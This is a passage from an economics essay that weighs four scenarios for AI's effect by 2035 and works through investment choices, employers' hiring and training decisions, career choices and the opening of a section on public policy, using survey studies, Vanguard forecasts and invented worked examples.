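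The total doesn't show when something is missing from the list, because the probabilities can still add up to 100 percent. The test for 2035 has a row for every result, but whoever fills in the probabilities may not have thought of every way to reach it. For example, a war could cut off the supply of advanced chips, or governments could ban the strongest models after an accident. Either would probably mean that AI had little effect, so a planner who had considered only slow technical progress would have set the probability for that row too low. One check is to ask several people, before they see the list, how AI could matter less or more than expected, and then see whether each answer fits somewhere in the list.

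These probabilities are less precise than their digits suggest. The 14.0 percent for rapid progress is an average of answers that mostly lie between 7 and 20 percent. The weighted total for little effect is 27.25 percent before rounding, but the last two digits come only from the multiplication. A decision that would change if the probability of replacement rose from 21 to 25 percent depends on a difference that nobody can defend. The range of 14 to 31 percent better reflects the uncertainty, and nobody needs a better estimate to choose an action that makes sense at both ends of it.

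Some forecasts for individual scenarios are impossible to reconcile with the overall forecast. An economist might give rapid progress an even chance and say that growth could then be anything from 0 to 10 percent, but expect overall growth of between 2 and 3 percent. No forecast for slower progress could make those answers consistent. Karger and colleagues checked their respondents' answers and invited them to fix contradictions. When they later fitted curves to the economists' forecasts, 11 to 21 percent of the sets, depending on the question, were still inconsistent. Some of these inconsistencies may come from the curves they chose, but the result suggests that even careful people struggle to keep forecasts for several scenarios consistent.

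Training improves forecasts somewhat. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a course that took less than an hour, using four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by American intelligence agencies. The course improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent compared with no training, as measured by the Brier score. This score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, so lower is better. Someone who gives 70 percent to an event that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09.

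A forecast about 2035 is harder to score, since the planner has to wait nine years for one result. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders, so expertise can help over long periods, though not reliably. The researchers chose things that seldom change to give the forecasters a fair chance, and AI forecasters don't have that advantage.

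## Investment decisions under each scenario

An investor might accept weights of 21 percent for replacement, 42 for amplification, 10 for new capabilities and 27 for little effect. To decide what to buy, she also has to work out who would receive the money in each scenario and how much of it share prices already include.

### Who gains

The large insurer in the earlier example pays $21 to have a person handle a claim and $12 to have AI do it. Replacement saves $9 per claim, which could go to the AI company, the insurer or its customers. If only one company sells an AI that is good enough, it can raise its fee by nearly $9. If several companies sell one, competition leaves the saving with the insurer. Once rival insurers have the same AI, they cut their premiums to win customers, and the customers get the $9.

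Investors call a company's protection from such competition a moat. AI companies with weak moats can do badly even if AI does very well. Someone who owns a small piece of every company is less exposed to this competition, because she owns both the companies that make AI and the companies that use it. She misses only the gains that go to customers and workers.

The table gives a rough judgment of who gains, based on the mechanisms behind each scenario.

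| Group | Replacement | Amplification | New capabilities | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of AI | Gain if moats are strong | Gain if moats are strong | Gain if they own the discoveries or can charge for them | Lose much of what they spent |
| Firms that use AI | Gain until rivals catch up | Gain if sales grow | A few gain a great deal | Gain slightly |
| Owners of capital in general | Gain most | Gain moderately | Gain, with large differences between companies | Little change |
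| Workers | Exposed workers lose, others may gain | Most gain if demand is elastic | Gain as customers, uncertain as employees | Little change |
| Firms with obsolete products | Lose | Some lose | Lose most | Mostly survive |

Products can become obsolete in more than one scenario. Under amplification, a firm that sells simple software may lose customers who can now write their own. Under new capabilities, a new cure can destroy the sales of an older drug within a few years, even if the older drug's maker uses AI well.

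Lascelles has published ratings for several of these groups, on a scale from five minus signs to five plus signs. In his minor-technology scenario, the technology giants earn a poor return on their spending, and the firms that adopt AI do somewhat better. If AI is a major technology, the giants earn a solid return and adopters benefit substantially, although some sectors suffer. He gives these two scenarios a combined probability of 70 percent, and in both of them adopters seem to do at least as well as the giants.

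His ratings vary more if AI is an unprecedented disruptor. AI makers, adopters and stock markets do best in the utopian branch. In the dystopian branch, even AI developers end up poor. In the mixed branch, businesses gain the most, while displaced workers are somewhat worse off despite government help. The ratings are evidence of how one investment firm reasons about its clients' money, not of what AI will do.

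### How Vanguard weighted its scenarios

In its December outlook, Vanguard (2025) assigned a probability and a range of returns to each of three scenarios for the next ten years. The last column below uses the midpoint of each range.

| Scenario | Probability | Yearly earnings growth | Yearly return on US shares | $100 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds expectations | 10% | 8% or more | 8 to 10% | $237 |
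| AI lifts US economic growth to 3% | 60% | 6 to 8% | 5 to 7% | $179 |
| AI disappoints | 30% | 3 to 5% | −2 to 2% | $100 |
| Weighted average | | 6 to 7% | 4 to 5% | $161 |

Vanguard expected high-quality American bonds to return about 4 percent a year, which would turn $100 into $148 over ten years. It did not give a separate bond return for each scenario. Shares would return more than bonds on average unless the probability of disappointment rose to about 47 percent. The main reason to choose bonds is the 30 percent chance that shares would return only the original investment after ten years, when that money would buy less.

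Vanguard's model portfolio held 40 percent shares and 60 percent bonds, the reverse of the usual mix. Forty percent was the minimum Vanguard set for shares, so the figure might have been lower without that limit. Within shares, the portfolio leaned toward American value stocks, with an expected return of roughly 7 percent, and shares from other developed countries, at roughly 6 percent. Value stocks are cheap relative to the company's assets, while growth stocks, which include most of the companies building AI, are expensive, usually because investors expect profits to rise quickly.

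These scenarios describe how much AI helps the economy but not how it affects workers. The 3 percent growth in the middle scenario requires AI to assist with about 30 percent of working hours by 2035, up from 12 percent, which could happen under either amplification or replacement.

Vanguard has become more confident about AI over time. On an earlier episode of the firm's *Better Vantage* podcast, Vanguard's chief economist, Joe Davis, put the chance that AI transforms the economy close to 50 percent, and the chance of a future dominated by government deficits at 30 to 40 percent. In June 2026, Saleheen and Ferreira (2026), two of the firm's economists, forecast American growth of 3 percent for 2027 and called AI "increasingly likely" to be transformative, but they gave no new probabilities for the three scenarios. Vanguard's *Setting realistic expectations* (2026) reports that the firm's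 return forecasts did change.

| Expected yearly return over ten years | December 2025 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US shares | 4 to 5% | 4.2 to 6.2% | 4.8 to 6.8% |
| High-quality US bonds | About 4% | 4.3 to 5.3% | 5.1 to 6.1% |
| Shares in other developed countries | About 6% | 4.5 to 6.5% | 5.3 to 7.3% |

The advantage of American shares over bonds, using the midpoint of each range, shrank from 0.5 percentage points to 0.2 in a year when the firm grew more optimistic about AI. Bond yields had risen, partly because the companies building AI data centers were borrowing heavily and competing with governments for the same savings.

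That borrowing also makes bonds less reliable protection against a fall in AI shares. *The AI buildout comes to the bond market* (Baynes, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued about $35 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, $93 billion in 2025 and $132 billion in the first seven months of 2026. Baynes considers these companies exceptionally strong borrowers, but an investor who buys a broad bond fund for protection now lends more of her money to the same companies. She can avoid this by buying government bonds instead.

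### Why a boom could favor the users

Vanguard expects the companies that use AI to reward shareholders better than the companies that make it, even if AI transforms the economy. One of its reasons is that leaders in a new technology rarely stay ahead. In 2013 the chip designer Nvidia was the 380th-largest company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and in 2025 it became the first company to be worth $5 trillion. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta built their businesses on internet and mobile networks from the late 1990s and early 2000s. The next leading companies could use today's data centers in the same way.

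Vanguard also compared $3.1 trillion of AI investment between 2025 and 2027 with the present value of the profits that might follow over 25 years. If shareholders capture 40 percent of the value that AI creates and demand a 15 percent yearly return for the risk, the investment loses $0.9 trillion. If they capture 70 percent and demand only 10 percent, it gains $4.1 trillion. The investment loses money under every other combination Vanguard tried.

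This result depends heavily on the required return. A dollar of profit in ten years is worth 39 cents today at 10 percent, but 25 cents at 15 percent. Anyone who thinks 15 percent is too high for companies as strong as Microsoft would find the investment more attractive than Vanguard does.

In *Implications of rising bond yields* (Aliaga-Díaz and Hallam, 2026), Roger Hallam, who manages Vanguard's interest rate investments, suggests that the price of using AI may fall as capacity grows or as new technology undercuts current models. Everyone would then have AI at very low cost. He thinks this would be great for the economy, but less so for companies that had spent billions and couldn't earn the money back.

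The historical evidence for this pattern is weaker than Vanguard implies. Davis writes that leadership passes from builders to users "every time a great technology transforms the world". Aguirre and Muirhead (2026), in *The next wave of AI investing may look very different*, sorted the quarters from 1900 to 2023 by whether a major technology was emerging or spreading. Value stocks beat growth stocks in both phases, by about 6.6 percentage points a year while a technology spread and by 2.9 points while it emerged.

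Value stocks therefore did better in both phases, which supports a general preference for cheap shares as much as a theory about AI. Only a few such technologies have emerged since 1900, and nobody can be sure that one has stopped emerging until some time afterward. Value stocks also aren't necessarily shares in companies that use AI well. Vanguard's *Market perspectives* (2026) reports that value stocks have lagged behind the historical pattern four years into the present cycle. Vanguard treats this as room to catch up, but it could equally mean that AI is different.

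The results for 2026 are mixed, and a single year can't show whether a ten-year forecast is right. Shaan Raithatha, another of the firm's economists, notes that shares in seven of the largest American technology companies lost 1 percent in the first half of the year, while the S&P 500 returned 9 percent. But makers of chips and computer hardware, which are also builders, did better than any other part of the American market in the same months.

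### When prices already assume success

Suppose a share will be worth $150 if AI succeeds and $50 if it doesn't. Other investors put the chance of success at 80 percent, so, ignoring interest, the share costs 0.8 × $150 + 0.2 × $50, or $130. An investor who puts the chance at 60 percent values it at $110, so she would expect to lose $20 on average by buying it, even though she thinks AI will probably succeed. An investor can expect to profit from a scenario only if she believes it is more likely, or more lucrative, than the price implies.

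The same thing can happen to a whole market. The price-earnings ratio is the price of a share divided by the company's yearly profit per share. In Vanguard's middle scenario, profits grow by about 7 percent a year. If the ratio falls from 25 to 20 over ten years (invented numbers), share prices rise by only 4.6 percent a year. Dividends of a little over 1 percent bring the total return to about 6 percent a year, the middle of Vanguard's range.

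If AI disappoints, profits still grow by about 4 percent a year and end up 48 percent higher. The ratio of share prices to profits would have to fall by almost 40 percent for shareholders to earn nothing, even with dividends of 1 percent a year. Most of their loss comes from having paid for more growth than occurred.

Investors disagree about how much future success is already reflected in share prices. In a July video from Vanguard (2026), Roger Aliaga-Díaz, who heads its portfolio construction, argued that even the most optimistic earnings would not justify the valuations of AI's builders. By September he thought that rising earnings expectations could sustain them, though the market still seemed "priced for the more optimistic scenario". In *Equity Lens August 2026*, a summary of research at the investment firm Schroders, Lamont (2026) found that many big technology companies were at or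 near their cheapest valuations in a decade. Both views can be correct, because a share can be cheap relative to forecast profits and still expensive if the forecasts are too high. Hallam makes a similar point, calling price-earnings ratios elevated but the pace of earnings growth extreme.

The forecast income has to cover large investments. Baynes reports that analysts expect the five big cloud companies together to invest nearly $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in each of the next four years. To earn 10 percent a year on $1 trillion of equipment that lasts seven years, they would need about $205 billion a year after running costs. After four years of investing at that rate, they would need more than $800 billion a year.

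Much of this spending is hard to cancel. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites Bloomberg's late-October count of the same five companies' commitments, which includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI.

AI shares then fell sharply. On November 5, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5 percent, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in December. During those two months, OpenAI released the AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that Aaronson described, and Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. An investor who correctly predicted these results and bought chip shares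 in early October would have lost money by the end of November. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

Lower prices also improve the outlook for anyone who buys afterward. If a share's eventual price and dividends don't change, paying 12 percent less for it adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to the return over ten years. Vanguard's latest forecasts use prices from the end of September, so they leave out both this effect and any bad news about future profits that the fall may reflect.

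### One company, three projects

A company deciding how to use AI can't invest in every outcome. Suppose it has money for only one of three projects. The table gives invented figures, in millions of dollars, for what each project would earn or lose under the four scenarios.

| Project | Replacement (21%) | Amplification (42%) | New capabilities (10%) | Little effect (27%) | Expected value | Largest regret |
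|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automating tasks | 6 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1.93 | 14 |
| Tools and training for staff | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2.88 | 12 |
| New products | 0 | 1 | 15 | −4 | 0.84 | 6 |

The expected value is the average payoff weighted by probability. For tools and training it is 0.21 × 1 + 0.42 × 5 + 0.10 × 3 + 0.27 × 1, or $2.88 million, the highest of the three. Tools and training remain the best choice even if the probabilities are quite uncertain. If replacement has a 31 percent chance and amplification only 32 percent, their expected value falls to $2.48 million, while that of automation rises from $1.93 million to $2.33 million. New products would have the highest expected value only if the chance of new capabilities rose above about 23 percent, assuming the chances of the other three scenarios shrank in proportion.

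Regret is the difference between what a project earns and what the best project would have earned in the same scenario. If new capabilities arrive, a company that chose tools earns $3 million instead of $15 million, a regret of $12 million. A cautious manager might pick the project whose largest regret is smallest, which here is new products.

The two rules lead to different choices because the regret rule doesn't use probabilities. The $15 million payoff determines its result despite having only a 10 percent chance. The rule is also cautious in an unusual sense, since it leads to the one project that could lose $4 million. A manager who mainly wants to avoid losses would choose tools, which earn at least $1 million in every scenario.

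More strangely, removing one option can reverse how the regret rule ranks the other two. If the company discovers that it can't make new products, the most it can earn under the new capabilities scenario is the $3 million from tools. The largest regret is then $3 million for automation and $5 million for tools, so automation now ranks above tools. This happens even though the manager would not have chosen new products over tools on expected value.

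Expected value is the better guide when a company has some basis for its probabilities and makes many decisions of this size, so that good and bad luck roughly cancel out. The regret rule makes more sense when the probabilities are little better than guesses and the company could lose its market by missing a major change, as a film camera maker could by ignoring digital cameras. A company with only $3 million in the bank has to reject new products before applying either rule, because neither protects it from bankruptcy.

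Dividing the money may be better than following either rule strictly. If half the budget buys half the payoff, splitting it evenly between tools and new products has an expected value of $1.86 million and a largest regret of $6 million. That regret is no larger than for new products alone, and the expected value is more than twice as high. But half the budget doesn't always buy half the payoff. For example, a company earns nothing from a drug it has only half tested.

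All of these payoffs also depend on competitors. Under replacement, automation earns the company $6 million only if it keeps its savings. If every rival automates too, customers may get most of those savings, and a company that didn't automate could lose sales to cheaper competitors.

### Whether exposed workers should own more capital

Most people's largest investment is their ability to earn. A claims handler who expects to earn $60,000 a year for 30 more years has most of her wealth in a single occupation. Replacement would reduce the value of that occupation and raise the income of people who own capital. It therefore seems sensible for her to hold more shares than someone whose job is safe, as insurance that would pay her when her job paid less.

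The amounts make this difficult. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, which would cost her $6,900 a year. Total income from capital is 81 percent higher, but much of that goes to people who paid for the new data centers and software. The capital stock is 56 percent larger, so each dollar of capital earns only about 16 percent more (1.81 / 1.56 = 1.16). To make up for her lost pay, she would need investments that already earn about $43,000 a year, which would take roughly $860,000 at a 5 percent return. If she lost her job, she would need far more.

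Shares insure a worker against replacement better if capital is harder to build, because existing owners then gain more per dollar and workers lose more. They also insure her better if share prices jump when investors realize that replacement is coming. But if prices already reflect that expectation, she pays for the gain when she buys the shares.

Shares can also fall while jobs disappear, as in Lascelles' dystopia. A claims handler who lost her job in such a slump would have to sell her shares at low prices to pay the rent. She probably needs several months of expenses in cash before she buys any shares. After that, a fund that covers many industries and countries is a safer hedge than shares in AI companies, because she doesn't know whether the money that paid her wages will go to the companies that make AI, the companies that use it or the owners of something else.

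The workers with the most reason to buy this insurance often can't afford it. Young people in exposed occupations have had the most trouble finding work, and few of them have had time to save. Borrowing to buy shares would add debt to the risk they already carry.

If AI disappoints, an engineer at an AI company may lose her job just as the shares she received as pay lose much of their value, so she has a good reason to sell some of them and buy government bonds.

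## Hiring and training decisions under each scenario

Employers have to decide whether to keep training beginners before anyone knows which scenario is coming. If they stop and later regret it, they have to wait years for new beginners to gain experience.

### What each scenario implies for an employer

The hospital group has 100 radiologists today. In the invented figures, it will need 60 in ten years under replacement and between 105 and 120 under the other scenarios. If 3 percent of its radiologists leave each year, about 74 of the 100 will still be there. The group would then have to hire about 31 people under little effect, 41 under amplification and 46 under new capabilities, and a few more if some recruits leave. Under replacement, it could hire nobody for ten years and still have 14 more radiologists than it needs. Whether replacement happens therefore matters far more to a training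 program than which of the other scenarios happens.

Decisions about whom to hire and whether to train them also differ by scenario. The table gives rough judgments based on the mechanisms behind each scenario.

| Scenario | Number of hires | Seniority | Skills | Train beginners or hire experience? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Few or none in exposed jobs | Mostly experienced | Checking AI's work, handling exceptions, taking legal responsibility | Hire, because other firms are letting people go |
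| Amplification | More if sales grow faster than output per worker, otherwise fewer | Mixed | Knowledge of the field, and working with AI | Train, because experienced people are scarce and expensive |
| New capabilities | Few at first, more if the product sells and takes people to supply | Fast learners of any age | Testing, and skills that no course teaches yet | Train, because nobody has experience with the product |
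| Little effect | Enough to replace those who leave | As now | As now | As now |

Experienced people are easiest to hire under replacement, because other firms are dismissing them. Under amplification, every firm wants the same people, so their pay rises and training becomes cheaper than hiring. A manager who cuts the junior intake and plans to hire experienced staff later is therefore assuming replacement will happen, perhaps without realizing it.

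AI can also make experienced people more valuable for a while, because somebody has to judge what it produces. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes execution, producing a first version, from evaluation, deciding whether that version is correct. In one example, software can check 20 percent of the drafts and people have time for half of the rest, so 60 percent get checked. If AI doubles the number of drafts and people have no extra time to check them, the share falls to 40 percent. Even in its Age of Displacement scenario, the World Economic Forum lists a shortage of people to design and oversee AI among the main risks to businesses.

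### An experiment on German tax firms

Employers can act on a scenario only if they believe in it. *Beliefs about Bots* (Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar, 2025) surveyed 1,736 German tax advisory firms between November 2024 and April 2025 to find out what happens when employers' beliefs change. Half of the firms had nine employees or fewer.

The researchers asked each firm what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could already do. They then showed a randomly chosen three-quarters of the firms how some or all of their answers compared with estimates from the research institute of Germany's Federal Employment Agency. The institute put the share at 100 percent for tax clerks, 80 percent for certified tax assistants, 62 percent for tax advisors and 57 percent for auditors. Nearly every firm had guessed too low, and 99 percent had done so for tax clerks. Firms that saw all four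 figures raised their own estimates by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks, 12 for assistants and 9 for advisors and auditors.

The table shows what a change of belief of that size did to their plans and expectations.

| Plan or expectation | Without the information | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | None detectable |
| Dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | None detectable |
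| Revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Firms planning further training | 76% | +5 |
| Firms planning to adopt AI | 71% | +9.4 |

The firms also became more likely to expect new tasks, especially writing instructions for AI (up 4.8 points) and working with legal software (up 3.9 points). They still planned to employ clerks after learning that a computer could do all of a clerk's core tasks. Their plans look like amplification, with owners keeping most of the gains.

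Several features of the industry help explain this. The government fixes many of the fees, so a firm whose clerks work faster can't easily lower its prices and takes on more clients instead. Clerks were also hard to find, with more than 3.5 vacancies for each unemployed clerk in 2023. Some owners wrote that tax advice is a "people's business" and that clients want to hand over a box of receipts and talk to someone. An employer that had to match competitors' lower prices and had plenty of applicants might react differently. Firms that already used AI regularly planned fewer dismissals but also fewer hires, so their workforces could still shrink as people left and weren't replaced.

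Brüll and colleagues checked the plans against real job advertisements from April to August 2025 and again found no effect. Only 1.3 percent of firms would normally have advertised a job, and the results are compatible with anything from about 15 percent fewer firms doing so to almost 40 percent more. That range is too wide to support their conclusion that the data exclude even moderate effects.

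### What firms expect and what they have done

Larger surveys also find small changes so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the past three years. Over the next three years, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to cut employment by 0.7 percent. These averages are consistent, since a firm with those gains in productivity and output needs about 0.6 percent fewer workers. The executives apparently expect demand to grow a little more than half as fast as productivity. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

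Firms' expectations vary widely around the average. According to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, a summary of the same research, roughly 60 percent of firms expect no effect on jobs over the three years, while around 5 percent expect to lose more than one job in twenty.

For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms in the summer of 2026 how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. Thirty-one percent expected to hire fewer beginners, and 5.5 percent expected to hire more. For experienced staff, the figures were 25 and 10 percent. Most firms expected no change for either group. The researchers had predicted that AI would increase the hiring of experienced people, but more firms expected to reduce it than to increase it, and the gap was wider for beginners. Because the survey counted firms rather than jobs, a few fast-growing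 employers could still offset many small cuts.

Their experiment suggests that employers care more about the work a beginner would do than about her being a beginner. Each manager imagined a lasting need for extra help with entry-level work. Some read that the work was standardized, such as maintaining data, and others that it required judgment, such as preparing individual recommendations. The second group was less willing to use AI instead of hiring someone, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. The managers were answering questions about an imaginary vacancy, without wages or software prices, so their answers show the direction of the effect better than its size.

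Poor business results also seem to affect what managers say about AI. Among firms whose revenue was falling and likely to keep falling, 42 percent expected AI to reduce their hiring of beginners, compared with 28.5 percent of firms with neither steady growth nor steady decline. Struggling firms may have more reason to automate, or they may be blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

Counts of what firms have done are reassuring about layoffs. The New York Fed titled the report on its regional survey *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). In that survey, 61 percent of service firms were using AI, up from 40 percent a year earlier (Kaufman, *Everyone Is Wrong About AI and Jobs. The Data Just Proved It*, 2026). American employers announced 617,189 job cuts from January to October 2026, 44 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025 (EconoTimes, *Survey*,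 2026). But neither count shows when a firm stops hiring beginners, which is where payroll records suggest the change has begun.

### Klarna, Ford and IBM

Some employers have cut too far. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, relied on an AI chatbot to reduce customer service costs. In 2025 it began recruiting human representatives again, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had gone too far, according to the Associated Press article *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...* (Bussewitz, 2026).

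Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control performed worse than expected. Vice president Charles Poon admitted that the company had wrongly thought it could get a high-quality product by giving AI its design requirements. Illingworth writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026) that Ford had let such engineers go, and that it came first among mainstream brands in a well-known study of new-car quality the week Poon spoke. This was only a partial reversal. The 350 include promotions and new recruits as well as returning staff, Ford added them over three years, and a spokesperson still credited AI with an important part of the improvement.

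While some firms cut beginners, IBM is tripling its graduate hiring, Illingworth reports, even though its AI agent answers 94 percent of employees' questions to the personnel department. This may not add many jobs if the original intake was small. IBM's own research suggests that it might want recruits who can oversee AI. In a survey that IBM (2026) published in September, 71 percent of personnel chiefs named the ability to supervise, check and overrule AI as the most essential skill in their workforce, while only 29 percent of employees ranked judgment as important. IBM sells AI to businesses, so it benefits if employers believe that AI and new staff complement each other.

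Nobody knows how common reversals like Klarna's are. *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a survey by the testing company SHL of 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, in which 16 percent said that AI had replaced them and that their employer had later asked them back. That figure is hard to believe because only 1 percent of laid-off American workers in a Gallup survey gave AI or automation as the main reason, as reported in *Workers who don't use AI more likely to be laid off* (Revell, 2026). Workers may not know why they lost their jobs, but if AI had replaced a sixth of all employees, Gallup's respondents would almost certainly have named it more often.

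Reversing a layoff can be expensive. In the SHL survey, 51 percent of workers whose employers had asked them back wanted a substantial raise, and 8 percent refused to return. Some employers avoid paying more by hiring elsewhere. The research firm Forrester expects companies to quietly reverse half of their AI layoffs by hiring offshore or at lower pay, as Stan (2026) reports in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*.

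Managers often discover what employees did only after those employees have left. Betsy Summers, a Forrester analyst, told the Associated Press that companies overlook work outside the formal job description, such as building trust within a team. Writing down how experienced staff do their work before they leave is therefore a no-regret action, worth taking whichever scenario arrives. The notes help managers automate the job under replacement and train beginners under the other two scenarios.

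### The value of keeping a training intake

A firm can rehire a customer service agent within weeks. Experienced professionals take longer to find because their supply today depends on how many people started years ago. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that entry-level jobs let an employer test recruits, teach them its routines and build a group of people it can promote.

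In Gan's model, the damage from hiring fewer beginners appears slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a profession has 100 experienced members, 3 percent of them leave each year, and a beginner needs ten years to become experienced. If the profession halves its intake today, it will still have 100 experienced members in ten years, so no shortage will be visible. Over the following ten years, the number will fall to 87. Restoring the full intake at the first sign of a shortage won't prevent the decline, because the new beginners also need ten years. Gan stresses that nobody has yet tested this prediction for AI, and it can't show up in data until the beginners who weren't hired would have become experienced.

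Keeping an intake therefore has option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In an invented example, a firm can spend $2 million to keep its intake for two years, by which time it will know whether replacement is coming. If it stops now and later needs people, rebuilding the program will cost $4 million, because it will have to find new trainers and pay high salaries to experienced staff in the meantime. The firm will need people in every scenario except replacement, which has a 21 percent chance in the running example.

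Stopping has an expected cost of 0.79 × $4 million, or $3.16 million. Keeping the intake costs $2 million whatever happens, so it is cheaper by $1.16 million on average. The two choices cost the same when

(1 − probability of replacement) × $4 million = $2 million

which gives a break-even probability of 50 percent. Even at 31 percent, the top of the range for replacement in the earlier calculations, stopping would cost $2.76 million. The firm can make this decision without a precise forecast.

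It does need a good estimate of the rebuilding cost.

| Cost of rebuilding | Break-even probability of replacement |
|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 20% |
| $3 million | 33% |
| $4 million | 50% |
| $8 million | 75% |

At $2.5 million, stopping is slightly cheaper. This is roughly the difference between a call center, which can train people quickly, and a radiology department, which cannot.

The result also depends on the firm learning something within the two years. If it is still uncertain by then and pays for two more years, it will have spent $4 million to avoid an expected cost of $3.16 million. A smaller intake may be the best choice. If half the intake costs $1 million and keeps the trainers in place, so that expanding later costs only $1 million, the expected total is $1.79 million.

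The 21 percent estimate is for the whole economy, and an employer should adjust it for its own work. An insurer whose juniors handle only simple claims could reasonably put the chance above 50 percent and stop hiring them.

An employer can also change what beginners practice on. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) outlines a call center career path that runs from answering calls to handling difficult cases, judging the quality of AI's answers, designing its conversations and finally supervising operations. On this path, beginners learn from the AI's mistakes more than from routine calls. It isn't clear that they learn as much by correcting AI as by doing the work, or that firms will pay to test this.

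### Letting other firms do the training

The option-value calculation assumes that the firm keeps the people it trains, but other firms can hire them away. Suppose an insurer spends $100,000 to train a claims handler, and her work is then worth $180,000 more than her pay to whichever insurer employs her (these numbers are also invented). If she stays, the insurer that trained her gains $80,000. If there is an even chance that a rival hires her as soon as she is trained, the insurer gets back $90,000 on average, which is $10,000 less than it spent. A rival that hires her gets the full $180,000 without paying for the training.

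Each insurer therefore does better by waiting for the others to train people. If they all wait, the supply of experienced handlers shrinks and every insurer is worse off. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns of this outcome in software, where cutting junior jobs can save firms money now but reduces the future supply of experienced engineers.

Ide (2025) explains in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* why trainees can't easily solve the problem by paying for their own training. Much of what they learn is tacit knowledge, which they can pick up only by working beside an expert. Banks won't lend against this knowledge because they can't repossess it, and most beginners have no savings. Beginners instead do simple work for low wages in exchange for training. When AI does that work more cheaply, they have nothing left to exchange.

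In Ide's model, automation can slow economic growth even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. The best experts automate and take on fewer beginners, so more beginners learn from weaker experts and later become weaker teachers themselves. The opposite can happen if AI saves the best experts so much time that they take on more beginners. Ide thinks the early evidence fits the slower-growth case better, but so far the only direct evidence on who learns from whom is anecdotes about graduates joining less prestigious firms.

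Training too few experts is a more serious problem under amplification and new capabilities, when the economy needs many experienced people. If replacement arrives and AI learns to evaluate as well as execute, the economy won't need the experts that firms failed to train. A single firm can't solve the problem by being optimistic about AI, because its rivals can still hire away the people it trains.

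### Choosing a career

A student faces the same uncertainty but has only one career to plan. If AI replaces workers, the better choices are jobs that combine many different tasks, require physical work in unpredictable places or depend on customers wanting a person. If AI amplifies workers, the better choice is deep expertise in a field where demand grows as prices fall. If AI creates new capabilities, it helps to be able to test and apply discoveries, for example in clinical trials. If AI has little effect, she can choose as students did before.

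Workers face a trade-off between specializing and staying broad. Rost and Stephany cite research in which specialists tended to work in better-paid occupations, while people with skills in several fields changed occupation more easily and more often moved to occupations less exposed to automation. For someone who thinks replacement is likely, that flexibility is worth some lost pay.

In every scenario, a student should learn a subject well enough to notice when AI is wrong. Microsoft says technology firms increasingly want graduates who can perform like today's mid-career professionals, so practice on real problems before graduation matters more than it used to. She should also learn to use AI, though the evidence that this protects a job is weak. In the Gallup survey, 62 percent of the people who had lost their jobs did not use AI, but they may have worked in industries that were shrinking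 for other reasons.

Her choice of first employer may matter as much as her choice of occupation. If Ide is right that beginners take on the skill of the people they work beside, a lower-paid job with an excellent teacher can be the better investment. Before accepting an offer, she can ask how many of the firm's senior staff started there as beginners and what the most recent beginners do all day.

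## Public policy under each scenario

An insurer that trains beginners may lose them to a rival, so every insurer has a reason to train too few. A government loses less when they change employers, because it taxes their later earnings wherever they work. It can also do things that no employer or investor can, such as taxing the gains from AI, insuring people against the loss of an occupation and deciding what AI may do without a person involved. The right measures depend on the scenario, because someone who has to learn a new job needs different help from someone who has no job to move to.

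### Replacement: income, taxes and ownership

In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe a severe replacement scenario for the United States. Annual productivity growth is 1 percentage point higher, the share of adults in the labor force falls by 4 percentage points over three decades, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of households. A government could respond by paying people directly, taxing owners of capital or helping more people become owners.

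In its simplest form, a universal basic income pays every person the same amount, with or without a job, so nobody has to prove that AI took their job. But paying everyone $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defense and interest. Taking money from existing benefits would reduce the extra spending, but it would also shift support away from poor, elderly and disabled people toward those who need it less. The usual objection, that a basic income discourages work, matters less if there are too few jobs anyway.

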